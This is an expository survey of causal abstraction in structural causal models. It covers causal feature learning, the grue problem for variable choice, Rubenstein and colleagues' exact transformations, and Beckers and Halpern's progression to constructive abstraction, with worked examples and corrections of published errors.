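About 75% of the maps in the El Niño class had an anomaly above +0.5°C, the usual threshold, and about 85% of those in the La Niña class had one below −0.5°C. About half of the La Niña maps were below −1.5°C, which counts as a strong event. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of El Niño maps above +1.5°C, over half and about a quarter.

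Two comparisons suggest that the relation between wind and temperature matters to this result. Ordinary clustering of the maps never identified the two phases more precisely, even with sixteen clusters. When the researchers shuffled the data in time, so that wind and temperature maps no longer matched, all four wind classes gave nearly the same temperature probabilities and neither phase appeared as a class.

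The evidence that these are causal macrovariables is much weaker. The data are purely observational, and the study included no experiments to decide which classes to merge. The theorem assumes that there is no feedback from sea temperatures to winds, but sea temperatures do change winds. The paper nevertheless claims that the theorem guarantees that all winds in a class have the same effect. The algorithm also compared average predicted temperatures, and two winds with the same average can produce different distributions. The data also did not determine the number of classes. With more than four, the algorithm still found the two phases but split them into smaller and smaller subsets.

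### One cause and one effect

Causal feature learning simplifies a single arrow from one low-level variable to another. The subsidiary variables in the 2015 paper come closest to a model with several macrovariables. They are coarser versions of C and E that ignore part of the causal information. The paper illustrates them with 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar makes half the neurons produce a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. C and E have four values each, but they divide into two separate mechanisms, one from horizontal bar to pulse and one from vertical bar to rhythm.

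A subsidiary cause must have an unambiguous effect on its own subsidiary effect, and its different values must have different effects. The vertical bar is not a subsidiary cause of the pulse, because when it is present the probability of a pulse is 0 or 0.8, depending on whether there is also a horizontal bar. Almost no systems have subsidiary causes, so finding some is good evidence of separate mechanisms, although the subsidiary causes all still belong to the same arrow.

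Simplifying each arrow in a chain X → Y → Z separately and joining the results can wrongly suggest that X affects Z. Suppose Y consists of two bits, A and B, where A copies X, B is an independent fair coin and Z copies B. X then has no effect on Z, because Y's classes depend only on A when Y is treated as an effect of X, and only on B when it is treated as a cause of Z. Ruling out such errors requires conditions on a map between whole models, which the 2017 definition of exact transformations supplies.

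### Grue-like variables

Causal feature learning also takes the low-level cause and effect as given. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" example shows why a choice of vocabulary needs defending. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. One can define grue in terms of green and blue, or green in terms of grue and bleen, so logic alone does not show which pair is more basic.

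Causal variables raise the same problem. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, showed that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe one causal system equally well. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, admits that Spirtes's example looks somewhat forced, but extends the result to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of others plus an error. He then examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help choose between the descriptions.

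An unheated house shows why neither is decisive on its own. Its indoor temperature is the outdoor temperature plus an independent amount of warmth from sunlight. In these usual variables, the outdoor temperature causes the indoor one. But one could also describe the house by the outdoor temperature and the difference between indoors and outdoors. These two variables are independent, with no arrow between them, and together they contain the same information as the original two.

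Observations fit both descriptions, and interventions can't distinguish between them unless one already knows which interventions act on a single variable. A thermostat that keeps the house at 20 degrees is a hard intervention on the indoor temperature, but in the description that uses the temperature difference, it makes that difference depend on the weather. A heater that keeps the house 5 degrees warmer than outside is a hard intervention on the difference, but in the description that uses the indoor temperature, it makes that temperature depend on the weather. Choosing the simpler description would mean choosing the one without an arrow, although most people would say that cold weather makes a house cold.

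Causal feature learning avoids part of this problem because it groups whole states by their effects, so renaming the states of the cause does not change the classes. The classes do depend on the choice of effect. If the effect is the indoor temperature, each outdoor temperature forms its own class, but if the effect is the difference, they all fall into one class. Chalupka accepts this dependence and rejects the idea of a single true set of macrovariables. He notes that the wind classes in the El Niño study would probably change if the effect were average income in the United States instead of sea temperature.

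Others have looked for reasons to prefer some variables over others. *The problem of variable choice* (2016) assumes that some choices are better for causal analysis and considers possible criteria. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, try to detect badly defined variables from the data by separating them into statistically independent components. In the house example, the independent components are the outdoor temperature and the warmth from sunlight, so this test alone would favour the difference over the indoor temperature.

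## Exact transformations (2017)

Spirtes and Scheines studied a single aggregate variable, and causal feature learning simplifies a single arrow. Rubenstein and colleagues compared whole models in a paper they presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2017. Rubenstein (2020), in *Advances in Latent Variable and Causal Models*, calls comparing whole models the key idea missing from earlier work. Whether an aggregate can serve as a causal variable depends on the rest of the model and on which interventions one wants to reason about.

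### Models with a list of interventions

An SCM in this framework consists of structural equations, a set of allowed interventions ordered by extension, and a probability distribution over contexts. The usual definition omits the set of interventions because it lets the modeller fix any variables at any values.

Rubenstein and colleagues also drop two common requirements, that the exogenous variables be independent and that the equations be acyclic. They instead require the equations to have exactly one solution, with probability one, under every allowed intervention. All acyclic models satisfy this condition, as do some cyclic ones. For example, the equations X = Y/2 + U1 and Y = X/2 + U2 have exactly one solution for all values of U1 and U2, but X = Y + U1 and Y = X + U2 have none unless U1 + U2 = 0.

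*Pragmatism and Variable Transformations in Causal Modelling* (Weichwald, 2019) describes a causal model as an ordered set of distributions. Equations are a more convenient way to specify these distributions than a list of probabilities, because they also yield a graph and show which variable each intervention sets. Weichwald argues that no causal model suits every purpose, so modellers should choose the allowed interventions to fit the task.

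### The definition

Let I_L and I_H be the allowed interventions of the low-level model M_L and the high-level model M_H, and let τ be any function from low-level to high-level states. M_H is an exact τ-transformation of M_L if there is a map ω from I_L to I_H with these properties:

1. ω is surjective, so every intervention in I_H equals ω(i) for some i in I_L.
2. ω is order-preserving, so i ≤ j implies ω(i) ≤ ω(j).
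3. τ(D_L(i)) = D_H(ω(i)) for every i in I_L.

The third condition is interventional consistency, the commuting square described at the start. The first condition ensures that every high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart. Without the first condition, one could add do(S = 3) to the high-level model of two binary causes, whose total S never exceeds 2, and assign it any effect without violating the third.

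Surjectivity also means that if every low-level intervention corresponds to something a person could physically do, then so does every high-level one. The low-level correspondence is itself an assumption. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, ask which real actions count as which interventions in a model. For example, an action that counts as an intervention on a treatment should presumably change the treatment's distribution in the right way and leave other aspects of the system alone.

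If I_H contains the null intervention ∅, the first two conditions imply that ω(∅) = ∅. Since ω is surjective, ω(i) = ∅ for some i. Order preservation and ∅ ≤ i then give ω(∅) ≤ ω(i) = ∅, so ω(∅) = ∅, because ∅ extends only itself.

The definition requires that i ≤ j imply ω(i) ≤ ω(j), but not the converse. If the converse also held, two low-level interventions with the same image would extend each other and so be identical. The high-level model would then need as many interventions as the low-level one, which would limit how much simpler it could be.

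The sum version of the test case satisfies the definition. As shown earlier, the third condition holds for the null intervention and the four joint settings of X1 and X2. If I_H consists of ∅, do(S = 0), do(S = 1) and do(S = 2), then ω is surjective, and it preserves order because the only order relations between distinct low-level interventions are between ∅ and each joint setting.

The difference version is not an exact transformation if ω sends both do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) to do(S = 1). But if I_H contains do(S = 1, Y = 1) and do(S = 1, Y = −1) instead of do(S = 1), the earlier map ω that also sets Y is surjective and order-preserving, so the difference version is an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern later ruled this out by letting τ determine ω.

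Some choices of τ allow no exact transformation. In the light-bulb model, suppose τ keeps only the number of shining bulbs and whether the room is light. Both quantities are still random after do(B1 = 0). Any high-level hard intervention other than ∅ would fix at least one of them, so only ∅ could match do(B1 = 0). But ∅ must also match the low-level model without intervention, where both bulbs sometimes shine, which can't happen after do(B1 = 0).

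### Composing transformations and interventions

Exact transformations compose. If M2 is an exact transformation of M1 through τ1 and ω1, and M3 is one of M2 through τ2 and ω2, then M3 is an exact transformation of M1 through the combined maps. For every allowed intervention i of M1,

τ2(τ1(D1(i))) = τ2(D2(ω1(i))) = D3(ω2(ω1(i))).

The combined ω is surjective and order-preserving because both of its parts are. A modeller can therefore simplify a system in several steps and check each step separately. Relabelling the variables and leaving the model unchanged are also exact transformations.

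The paper's main theorem is about carrying out one intervention after another. If i ≤ j, both squares in this diagram commute:

```
D_L(∅) --- do(i) ---> D_L(i) ----- do(j) ---> D_L(j)
  |                     |                       |
  τ                     τ                       τ
  |                     |                       |
  v                     v                       v
D_H(∅) - do(ω(i)) -> D_H(ω(i)) - do(ω(j)) -> D_H(ω(j))
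```

A horizontal arrow between two distributions means that the second intervention extends the first. The third condition ensures that the vertical arrows agree with the distributions in the bottom row. Order preservation guarantees the one remaining arrow, from D_H(ω(i)) to D_H(ω(j)).

Because of the left square, reasoning directly about temperature and pressure to find how heating affects a gas gives the same answer as changing the motion of every particle and computing the new temperature and pressure from the result. The right square extends this to further interventions on an already changed system. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that the high-level variables then count as causes in their own right, and that a claim like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only in such a case.

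### Two failures of order

Rubenstein and colleagues justify the order condition with two examples in which the distributions match but ω does not preserve order. Both resemble the sum version with noise added. The low-level variables are X1, X2 and Y = X1 + X2 + U3, and τ maps them to S = X1 + X2 and Y. The high-level equation for the effect is Y = S + V, where V has the same distribution as U3 and is independent of S when there is no intervention. The allowed low-level interventions are ∅, do(X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0).

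In the first example, X1 = U1 and X2 = −U1, so the two causes always cancel. The high-level variable S has the same distribution as U1 when nobody intervenes on it.

| Low-level intervention | S | Y | Matching high-level intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | U3 | do(S = 0) |
| do(X2 = 0) | U1 | U1 + U3 | ∅ |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) | 0 | U3 | do(S = 0) |

Noise-cancelling headphones work roughly like this, with X1 as the outside noise, X2 as the sound that cancels it and U3 as the music. The map ω sends the empty intervention ∅ to do(S = 0), which holds the noise at zero in the high-level model, and sends do(X2 = 0), which switches the cancelling off, to ∅. ω is surjective and the distributions agree in every row, but ω does not preserve the order of interventions, because ∅ ≤ do(X2 = 0) while do(S = 0) is not ≤ ∅.

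The second example shows that replacing order preservation with the simpler requirement that ω(∅) = ∅ would not repair the definition. Here X1 is always 1 and X2 = U2, and the high-level S has the same distribution as 1 + U2 when nobody intervenes on it.

| Low-level intervention | S | Y | Matching high-level intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 + U2 | 1 + U2 + U3 | ∅ |
| do(X2 = 0) | 1 | 1 + U3 | do(S = 1) |
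| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) | 0 | U3 | do(S = 0) |

For example, X1 could be a bulb that always shines and X2 one that flickers. Someone takes out the flickering bulb, which leaves one shining, and later takes out the other. The second action adds to the first. But in the high-level model, the first action sets the number of shining bulbs to 1 and the second sets it to 0, so the second contradicts the first. Someone using only the high-level model would conclude that they had to undo the first action before carrying out the second.

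Changing the high-level model would not give an exact transformation in either example, as long as the exogenous variables U1, U2 and U3 vary independently. In the first, do(X2 = 0) leaves both S and Y random, so only ∅ could match it, but ∅ has to match the untouched system, where S is always 0. In the second, only do(S = 1) and do(S = 0) can match the distributions. If do(X2 = 0) is removed from the allowed interventions, the only remaining action sets both causes to zero together. Both examples then have an exact transformation, although the first also needs a new high-level equation, S = 0.

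### Leaving variables out

Every practical model omits some variables. A model of cholesterol and heart disease, for example, might leave out stress and all other chemicals in the blood. Two theorems give conditions under which removing variables (marginalisation) is an exact transformation.

The first is about variables without children, meaning variables that appear in no other variable's equation. One can always remove these. The new model drops their equations, and ω drops any mention of them from the interventions. Suppose a drug's dose X affects its concentration M in the blood, which affects a response Y:

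X = U_X, M = X + U_M, Y = 2M + U_Y.

Removing Y turns do(X = 1, Y = 3) into do(X = 1) and do(Y = 3) into the null intervention. This loses no information about X and M, because changing Y never affects them.

A variable with children needs more care. The second theorem permits its removal from an acyclic model if no allowed intervention ever sets it. To remove M, substitute its equation into the equation of its child, which gives

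Y = 2X + 2U_M + U_Y.

The allowed interventions stay the same, and ω changes nothing. The noise in the concentration is now part of the noise in the response.

Whether the transformation is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose a doctor can also fix the concentration at 5 by infusion, so do(M = 5) is allowed. The response then becomes 10 + U_Y, and the dose still varies as before but no longer affects it. If U_X and U_Y vary independently, no hard intervention in a model of X and Y alone has this result. Intervening on X or Y would hold that variable constant, but both still vary here, and the null intervention would leave the response dependent on the dose. A model that omits the concentration is therefore exact for someone who can only change doses or responses, but not for this doctor.

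If M had two children, both would inherit U_M, so their noise terms would be correlated. The second theorem would therefore be false under most definitions of an SCM, which require independent exogenous variables. Rubenstein and colleagues also extend the theorem to cyclic models under further technical conditions, using the theory in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016).

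Since exact transformations compose, one can apply the two theorems repeatedly to reduce a large model to a subsystem. This removes downstream effects, merges intermediate steps into the equations that follow them, and turns unmodelled upstream causes into noise.

### Averages

The next theorem gives a condition under which averages are valid causal variables. The low-level model has n causes W1, …, Wn and m effects Z1, …, Zm. Each cause equals its own exogenous variable, and the effects are linear:

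Zi = Ai1·W1 + … + Ain·Wn + Fi,

where A is a matrix of coefficients and Fi is noise. The noise terms and the causes may have any joint distribution. The allowed interventions set all the causes, all the effects, all of both, or nothing.

Let τ replace the causes by their average Ŵ and the effects by their average Ẑ. If every column of A has the same sum a, the high-level model

Ẑ = (an/m)·Ŵ + F̂

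is an exact transformation, where F̂ is the average of the noise terms. The sum of column j is the total effect of Wj on all the Z variables, so the condition means that every cause has the same total effect.

The slope follows from adding up the effects:

Z1 + … + Zm = a(W1 + … + Wn) + F1 + … + Fm = anŴ + mF̂,

and dividing by m gives the high-level equation.

A noiseless example has two causes, two effects and A = [[1, 2], [2, 1]], whose columns both sum to 3. If W = (2, 4), then Z1 = 2 + 8 = 10 and Z2 = 4 + 4 = 8. The averages of W and Z are 3 and 9, and the slope is 3·2/2 = 3. If W = (0, 6), then Z = (12, 6), and the averages are again 3 and 9.

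The preprint of the 2017 paper and Rubenstein's thesis both give the slope as a/m, but the correct value is an/m, as Beckers and Halpern state. The slope a/m applies to the sum of the causes, not their average. In this example, a/m is 1.5, which would predict an average effect of 4.5 instead of 9. The preprint's proof also calls ω an order embedding, which would make it one-to-one, but ω sends both do(W = (2, 4)) and do(W = (0, 6)) to do(Ŵ = 3). The theorem still holds with the corrected slope because it only requires ω to preserve order.

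Suppose the matrix is instead [[1, 2], [0, 1]], whose columns sum to 1 and 3. Setting W to (2, 4) gives Z = (10, 4), with an average of 7, while setting it to (4, 2) gives Z = (8, 2), with an average of 5. The average cause is 3 in both cases, so it does not determine the average effect. The sum and difference versions of the test case have the same structure, except that their causes are binary. The sum version has A = [1, 1], with equal column sums, and the difference version has A = [1, −1].

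These conditions are demanding. Rubenstein and colleagues mention treating the motor cortex as a single unit instead of a collection of neurons. If two groups of neurons were each represented by their average, the theorem would require every neuron in the first group to have exactly the same total effect on the second group. It would also rule out stimulating a single neuron, which is only a partial intervention on the average. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that all their examples depend on restricting the interventions in this way, and that the transformations would no longer be exact if more interventions were allowed.

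Rubenstein also explains the result by adding Ŵ and Ẑ to the low-level model as functions of the original variables and then removing the original variables. Each intervention now induces a distribution over the two averages. But writing each average in terms of the remaining noise gives a model with no arrow from Ŵ to Ẑ, only a common cause of both. The distributions alone therefore do not determine the high-level equations, and someone still has to find equations and interventions that reproduce those distributions.

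### Ambiguity as failed exactness

Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous manipulations of Spirtes and Scheines result from transformations that are not exact. If two diets bring total cholesterol to the same level but affect heart disease differently, and ω maps both to the same intervention on total cholesterol, the third condition must fail for at least one of them.

On this account, whether the problem arises depends on which interventions people can make. Rubenstein's thesis describes a hypothetical case in which diet could change only HDL. Trials would then never conflict, and researchers would conclude that total cholesterol protects against heart disease. This would be an odd description of the biology, but it would correctly predict the effect of every diet. Similarly, HDL might consist of a common protective kind and a rare harmful kind. If every diet kept the two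 in the same ratio, researchers could treat HDL as a single protective variable and still predict every diet's effect correctly.

The formal definition requires slightly more than the first of these stories provides. Suppose that LDL is 120 in everyone, and that a risk score equals LDL − HDL. The total is HDL + 120, so the risk score is 240 minus the total. A high-level model with this equation is exact, where ω maps do(HDL = h) to do(total = h + 120). But if LDL varies from person to person, the total still varies under do(HDL = 50), so no hard intervention on the total matches it.

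Failed exactness also differs from ambiguity as Spirtes and Scheines defined it, since setting S = 1 in the sum version is ambiguous but the transformation is exact. Failed exactness is closer to their idea of an indeterminate effect, but a transformation can fail to be exact for other reasons. In the two-bulb example, every action has a single, definite result, and the only conflict is about whether one action can follow another.

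### Approximation, counterfactuals and choice

The third condition requires exact equality for every allowed intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues note that a small model with slight errors may be more useful than a complex accurate one, but leave a definition of approximate transformations to future work. Weichwald's thesis shows why such a definition is needed. The 2017 paper includes a theorem on processes that settle into an equilibrium, in which the noise stays constant over time. Weichwald proves that if fresh Gaussian noise enters at every step instead, no linear Gaussian SCM of the process's stationary distributions can be an exact transformation of it. Rubenstein came to regard exactness as "perhaps too strict", and his thesis refers readers to the 2019 work of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern on approximation.

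The paper also does not discuss counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Two models can induce the same distributions under every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. Let U1 and U2 be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let X = U1 in both models. In the first model, Y = U2, while in the second, Y equals U2 if X = 0 and 1 − U2 if X = 1. In both, Y is a fair coin whatever the value of X, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, with τ leaving every state unchanged. Suppose someone observes X = 0 and Y = 0, so U2 = 0. Had X been 1, Y would still have been 0 according to the first model, but 1 according to the second.

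The definition also gives no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Every model is an exact transformation of itself. A transformation is also exact if τ sends every state to the same value of a single high-level variable and ω sends every intervention to ∅, but the resulting model is useless. Rubenstein and colleagues cite the algorithms of Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt as work in a similar direction for discrete variables, and conjecture that exact transformations could help extend them to continuous ones. They also suggest fixing any two of M_L, τ and M_H and asking what the third must satisfy. For example, a scientist whose instruments fix τ could ask whether a model fitted to the measurements has a causal interpretation consistent with the underlying system.

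## From uniform transformations to constructive abstraction (2019)

The definition of an exact transformation allows any τ, any surjective and order-preserving ω, any list of allowed interventions and any distribution over contexts, as long as the square commutes. Beckers and Halpern objected that pairs of models can meet this definition even though nobody would call one a summary of the other. They tightened the definition in steps, from exact to uniform transformations and then to τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction.

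### Two unrelated models

Any two models, such as one of light bulbs and one of cholesterol, can be exact transformations of each other if their probabilities and allowed interventions are chosen suitably. Suppose one context in each model has probability 1, so that the light-bulb model is always in some state v and the cholesterol model is always in some state w, and only the null intervention is allowed in both. If τ maps every light-bulb state to w, then applying τ to the light-bulb distribution gives w probability 1, as the cholesterol model does. The cholesterol model is therefore an exact transformation of the light-bulb model. Mapping every cholesterol state to v likewise makes the light-bulb model an exact transformation of the cholesterol model.

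Beckers and Halpern attribute this problem to the probabilities. An exact transformation does not restrict how the high-level model behaves in states that no allowed intervention reaches with positive probability. When there are few allowed interventions and few possible contexts, almost any high-level model will satisfy the definition.

The difference version of the test case, where Y = X1 − X2 and τ keeps only S and Y, can pass in the same way if X2 is always 0. Suppose U2 = 0 with probability 1, the allowed interventions are ∅, do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0), and ω maps do(X1 = x, X2 = 0) to do(S = x). Then a high-level model with Y = S, where S has the same distribution as U1, is an exact transformation.

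Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to consider every distribution. They start with two models without probabilities, M_L and M_H, along with a map τ and a surjective, order-preserving map ω. M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L if, for every distribution over low-level contexts, some distribution over high-level contexts makes M_H an exact transformation of M_L.

This amounts to a condition on individual contexts. Beckers and Halpern prove that M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L exactly when there is a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that

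τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

If such a map τ_U exists, pushing any low-level distribution forward through it gives the high-level distribution that the definition requires. To prove the converse, we consider a distribution that puts all the probability on a single context u. The result of each low-level intervention is then certain, so the result of the matching high-level intervention must be too. Some high-level context must therefore give the right result for all the interventions at once, and τ_U can map u to it.

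That last step works only if there are countably many interventions. Beckers and Halpern include this condition in the proposition they use for the proof but omit it from the theorem. Suppose one can set X to any number between 0 and 1. In the low-level model, Y is always 0. In the high-level model, Y is 1 if X equals an exogenous number V, and 0 otherwise. If V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else, Y is 0 with probability 1 in both models, whatever value X is set to. But for each value of V, one setting of X gives Y = 1, so no single high-level context matches the low-level model.

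The difference version is not a uniform transformation with the ω above. In the context (U1, U2) = (0, 1), the low-level model has S = 1 and Y = −1 without intervention, but do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) gives S = 1 and Y = 1. The corresponding high-level context would have to give Y = −1 without intervention and Y = 1 under do(S = 1), with S = 1 in both cases. No high-level context can do this, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.

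However, the two unrelated models are still uniform transformations of each other under the τ from Beckers and Halpern's own example, although they write that neither is. This τ sends every light-bulb state to w, whatever the distribution over contexts, so the high-level model only has to put all its probability on the context that gives w. Their later requirement that τ be surjective excludes the example.

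### Computing ω from τ

Uniform transformations also leave the choice of ω free. Suppose a switch X1 and a lamp X2 can each be on (1) or off (0). In one model the switch controls the lamp, so X1 = U1 and X2 = X1. In the other they are unconnected, so X1 = U1 and X2 = U2. The allowed interventions are do(X1 = x) in the connected model and do(X1 = x, X2 = x) in the unconnected one, where x is 0 or 1.

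With these equations and interventions, Beckers and Halpern show that each model is a uniform transformation of the other. The map τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω pairs do(X1 = x) with do(X1 = x, X2 = x). Both interventions set both variables to x, so the square commutes. The example depends on omitting the null intervention. If both models allowed it, the connected model would no longer be a uniform transformation of the unconnected one under this τ, because the unconnected model can have the switch off and the lamp on.

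Beckers and Halpern see a conflict between the two maps. If τ changes nothing, ω should not turn an action on the switch into an action on both the switch and the lamp.

The same freedom lets the difference version pass again if ω always sets Y together with S. The high-level model can then be S = U_S and Y = U_Y, with no arrow between them. This is a uniform transformation even if all four joint settings of X1 and X2 are allowed.

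The solution is to compute ω from τ. Let Rst(x) be the set of all complete low-level states in which X = x, with any values for the other variables. Define Rst(y) in the same way for high-level states in which Y = y. Here X and Y can each stand for several variables. The induced map ω_τ is then

ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y),

where τ(Rst(x)) is the set of high-level states that τ assigns to the members of Rst(x). In other words, one lists the low-level states that are compatible with the intervention and translates them all. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω_τ sends the low-level intervention to that one. If not, ω_τ is undefined there.

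For the test case, where τ(x1, x2, y) = (x1 + x2, y), some of the results are:

| Low-level intervention | Compatible high-level states | Image under ω_τ |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Any S, any Y | ∅ |
| do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) | S = 1, any Y | do(S = 1) |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) | S = 1, any Y | do(S = 1) |
| do(X1 = 1) | S = 1 or 2, any Y | Undefined |
| do(Y = 1) | Any S, Y = 1 | do(Y = 1) |

The calculation uses τ and the variables' ranges but not the equations, so the table is the same for the sum and the difference. A modeller can no longer choose an ω that sets Y together with S.

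In another example from Beckers and Halpern, two advertisements influence 99 voters in an election, who form three groups of 33. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, the number of votes for the proposition in each group, and the winner. Making one voter vote for the proposition rules out a total of 0 for that voter's group but does not fix the total, so ω_τ is undefined for that intervention. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes the total, so ω_τ is defined.

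Rubenstein and colleagues had to require that ω preserve order, but ω_τ preserves it wherever it is defined. If j extends i, then every low-level state compatible with j is also compatible with i. The same then holds for the high-level states compatible with ω_τ(j) and ω_τ(i), so ω_τ(j) extends ω_τ(i).

Another example shows why τ must be surjective. Take any model and add a binary variable X* that influences all the others. When X* = 1 the original equations apply, and when X* = 0 the variables behave arbitrarily. Let τ send each original state to the same state with X* = 1 added. The enlarged model is then a uniform transformation of the original, although it is more detailed and includes behaviour the original lacks. Replacing ω with ω_τ would not exclude it, since ω_τ would add do(X* = 1) to every intervention and the square would still commute. Requiring τ to be surjective does exclude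 it, because τ sends no original state to a state with X* = 0.

These repairs lead to the definition of τ-abstraction. A model M_H with allowed interventions I_H is a τ-abstraction of M_L with allowed interventions I_L if:

1. τ is surjective.
2. There is a surjective map τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts such that τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) for every context u and every i in I_L.
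3. I_H consists of the images ω_τ(i) of the interventions i in I_L.

Because τ_U is surjective, every high-level context has a low-level counterpart. The definition does not involve probabilities, and τ determines ω. Every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation. The difference version is not a τ-abstraction if both do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) are allowed, because ω_τ maps both to do(S = 1) even though they have different effects on Y.

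### Strong abstraction

Whether one model is a τ-abstraction of another still depends on which interventions are allowed. If only the empty intervention ∅ is allowed, a model in which the switch controls the lamp is a τ-abstraction of one in which the lamp controls the switch, since the switch and lamp are always on or off together in both models.

Strong abstraction removes this choice. M_H is a strong τ-abstraction of M_L if it is a τ-abstraction when I_L contains every low-level intervention for which ω_τ is defined, and if the images of these interventions include every high-level intervention. The relation therefore depends only on τ and the two sets of equations.

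Beckers and Halpern use three examples to show how demanding this is. In one, the low-level model has three independent binary variables, X1 = U1, X2 = U2 and X3 = U3. The high-level model has two, Y1 = W1 and Y2 = W2, where W1 and W2 are exogenous. The map is

τ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 OR x3, x2 OR x3).

After do(X3 = 0), all four combinations of Y1 and Y2 are possible, depending on X1 and X2, so ω_τ sends do(X3 = 0) to the empty intervention ∅. But in the context (0, 0, 1), both Y1 and Y2 are 1 without intervention and 0 after do(X3 = 0). One high-level state cannot match both results, so this is not a strong abstraction. It is a τ-abstraction if every allowed low-level intervention includes X3 = 0, which rules out even ∅.

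A similar thing happens with an object's energy. The low-level variables are its mass M, velocity V and height H, and no equation connects them. The high-level variables are the kinetic energy K = ½MV² and the potential energy P = 9.81·MH. Setting the mass to 2 is compatible with every combination of K and P, because V and H can still take any values, so ω_τ sends do(M = 2) to ∅. But doubling the mass while velocity and height stay the same doubles both energies. For example, in the context where all three variables are 1, do(M = 2) raises P from 9.81 to 19.62.

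In both examples, ω_τ depends on which high-level states are compatible with an intervention, not on what the intervention does in a given context. ω_τ can therefore map an intervention to ∅ even if the intervention changes the high-level state.

The energy example fails only one of the two requirements for a strong abstraction, the commuting square, although Beckers and Halpern say it fails both. It meets the other requirement because every high-level intervention is the image of a low-level one. For example, do(M = 1, V = 2) fixes K at 2 and leaves P open, so its image is do(K = 2), and the other high-level interventions can be reached in a similar way. Allowing only ∅ and the interventions that set all three variables gives a useful τ-abstraction.

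In the remaining example, some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart. The low-level variables are the pixels of a 100 × 100 grid, each black or white. The high-level variables are UH, the number of black pixels in the upper half, and LH, the number in the left half. Each half has 5,000 pixels, and 2,500 pixels belong to both. Fixing UH means setting every pixel in the upper half, including the shared ones. LH can then take at most 2,501 of its 5,001 values, so no low-level intervention has do(UH = m) as its image, and one can only set UH and LH together.

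Beckers and Halpern call this a τ-abstraction that is not strong. Strictly, it isn't a τ-abstraction, because their definition of a high-level state includes impossible pairs such as UH = 5,000 and LH = 0, so τ is not surjective. Causal models with constraints, introduced later, can exclude such pairs. A single variable that counts the black pixels in the two halves together gives a strong abstraction.

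### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction does not allow a low-level variable to contribute to two high-level ones, as happens in all three examples. X3 affects both Y1 and Y2, the mass affects both energies, and the shared pixels count towards both totals.

Let the high-level variables be Y1, …, Yn. M_H is a constructive τ-abstraction of M_L if it is a strong τ-abstraction and one can divide the low-level variables into separate groups Z1, …, Zn and Zn+1 such that:

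- Z1, …, Zn each contain at least one variable.
- For each i from 1 to n, a function τi computes the value of Yi from the variables in Zi alone.
- τ consists of these functions together, so it ignores Zn+1.

The group Zn+1, which may be empty, contains the variables that the high-level model leaves out. When τ has this form and is surjective, every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, because one can set Yi by setting all of Zi.

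The sum version of the test case is a constructive abstraction. The groups are {X1, X2} for S and {Y} for the effect, and no variable is left out. Let the high-level equations be S = U_S and Y = S, and let τ_U(u1, u2) = u1 + u2. There are four kinds of intervention for which ω_τ is defined:

- Under ∅, both routes give S = u1 + u2 and Y = u1 + u2.
- Under do(X1 = x1, X2 = x2), both give S = x1 + x2 and Y = x1 + x2.
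- Under do(Y = y), both give S = u1 + u2 and Y = y.
- When all three variables are set, both give the translated values.

This test excludes the intervention do(X1 = 1) because ω_τ is undefined for it. So even strong and constructive abstractions do not cover every low-level intervention. Later definitions with soft interventions can include some of the excluded ones.

### Mediators and averages

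Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the notion people need most often. They say that all three kinds of example in the 2017 paper (leaving out variables, taking averages, and replacing a process with its equilibrium) are constructive abstractions. But their definition excludes most of these examples.

In the earlier drug example, the dose X affects the drug's concentration M in the blood, which affects the response Y. A model of dose and response leaves out the mediator M, so τ(x, m, y) = (x, y). Rubenstein and colleagues permit this if no allowed intervention sets M. But a strong abstraction must allow every intervention for which ω_τ is defined, including do(M = 0). Since do(M = 0) is compatible with every pair (x, y), ω_τ maps it to the empty intervention ∅. The square then commutes only if setting the concentration to 0 never changes the response.

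In a binary version of the chain, let X = U, M = X and Y = M. In the context U = 1, the pair (X, Y) is (1, 1) without intervention and (1, 0) after do(M = 0). Both pairs would have to equal the high-level state under the empty intervention ∅, which is impossible because they differ. The model of X and Y is therefore not a strong abstraction of the chain, and hence not a constructive one.

The same argument applies to every variable that τ ignores. Any intervention on such variables alone maps to ∅, so it must leave the high-level state unchanged in every context. A modeller can therefore leave out side effects, but not mediators or common causes that affect the remaining variables. This is a severe restriction because practical models nearly always leave out some intermediate steps.

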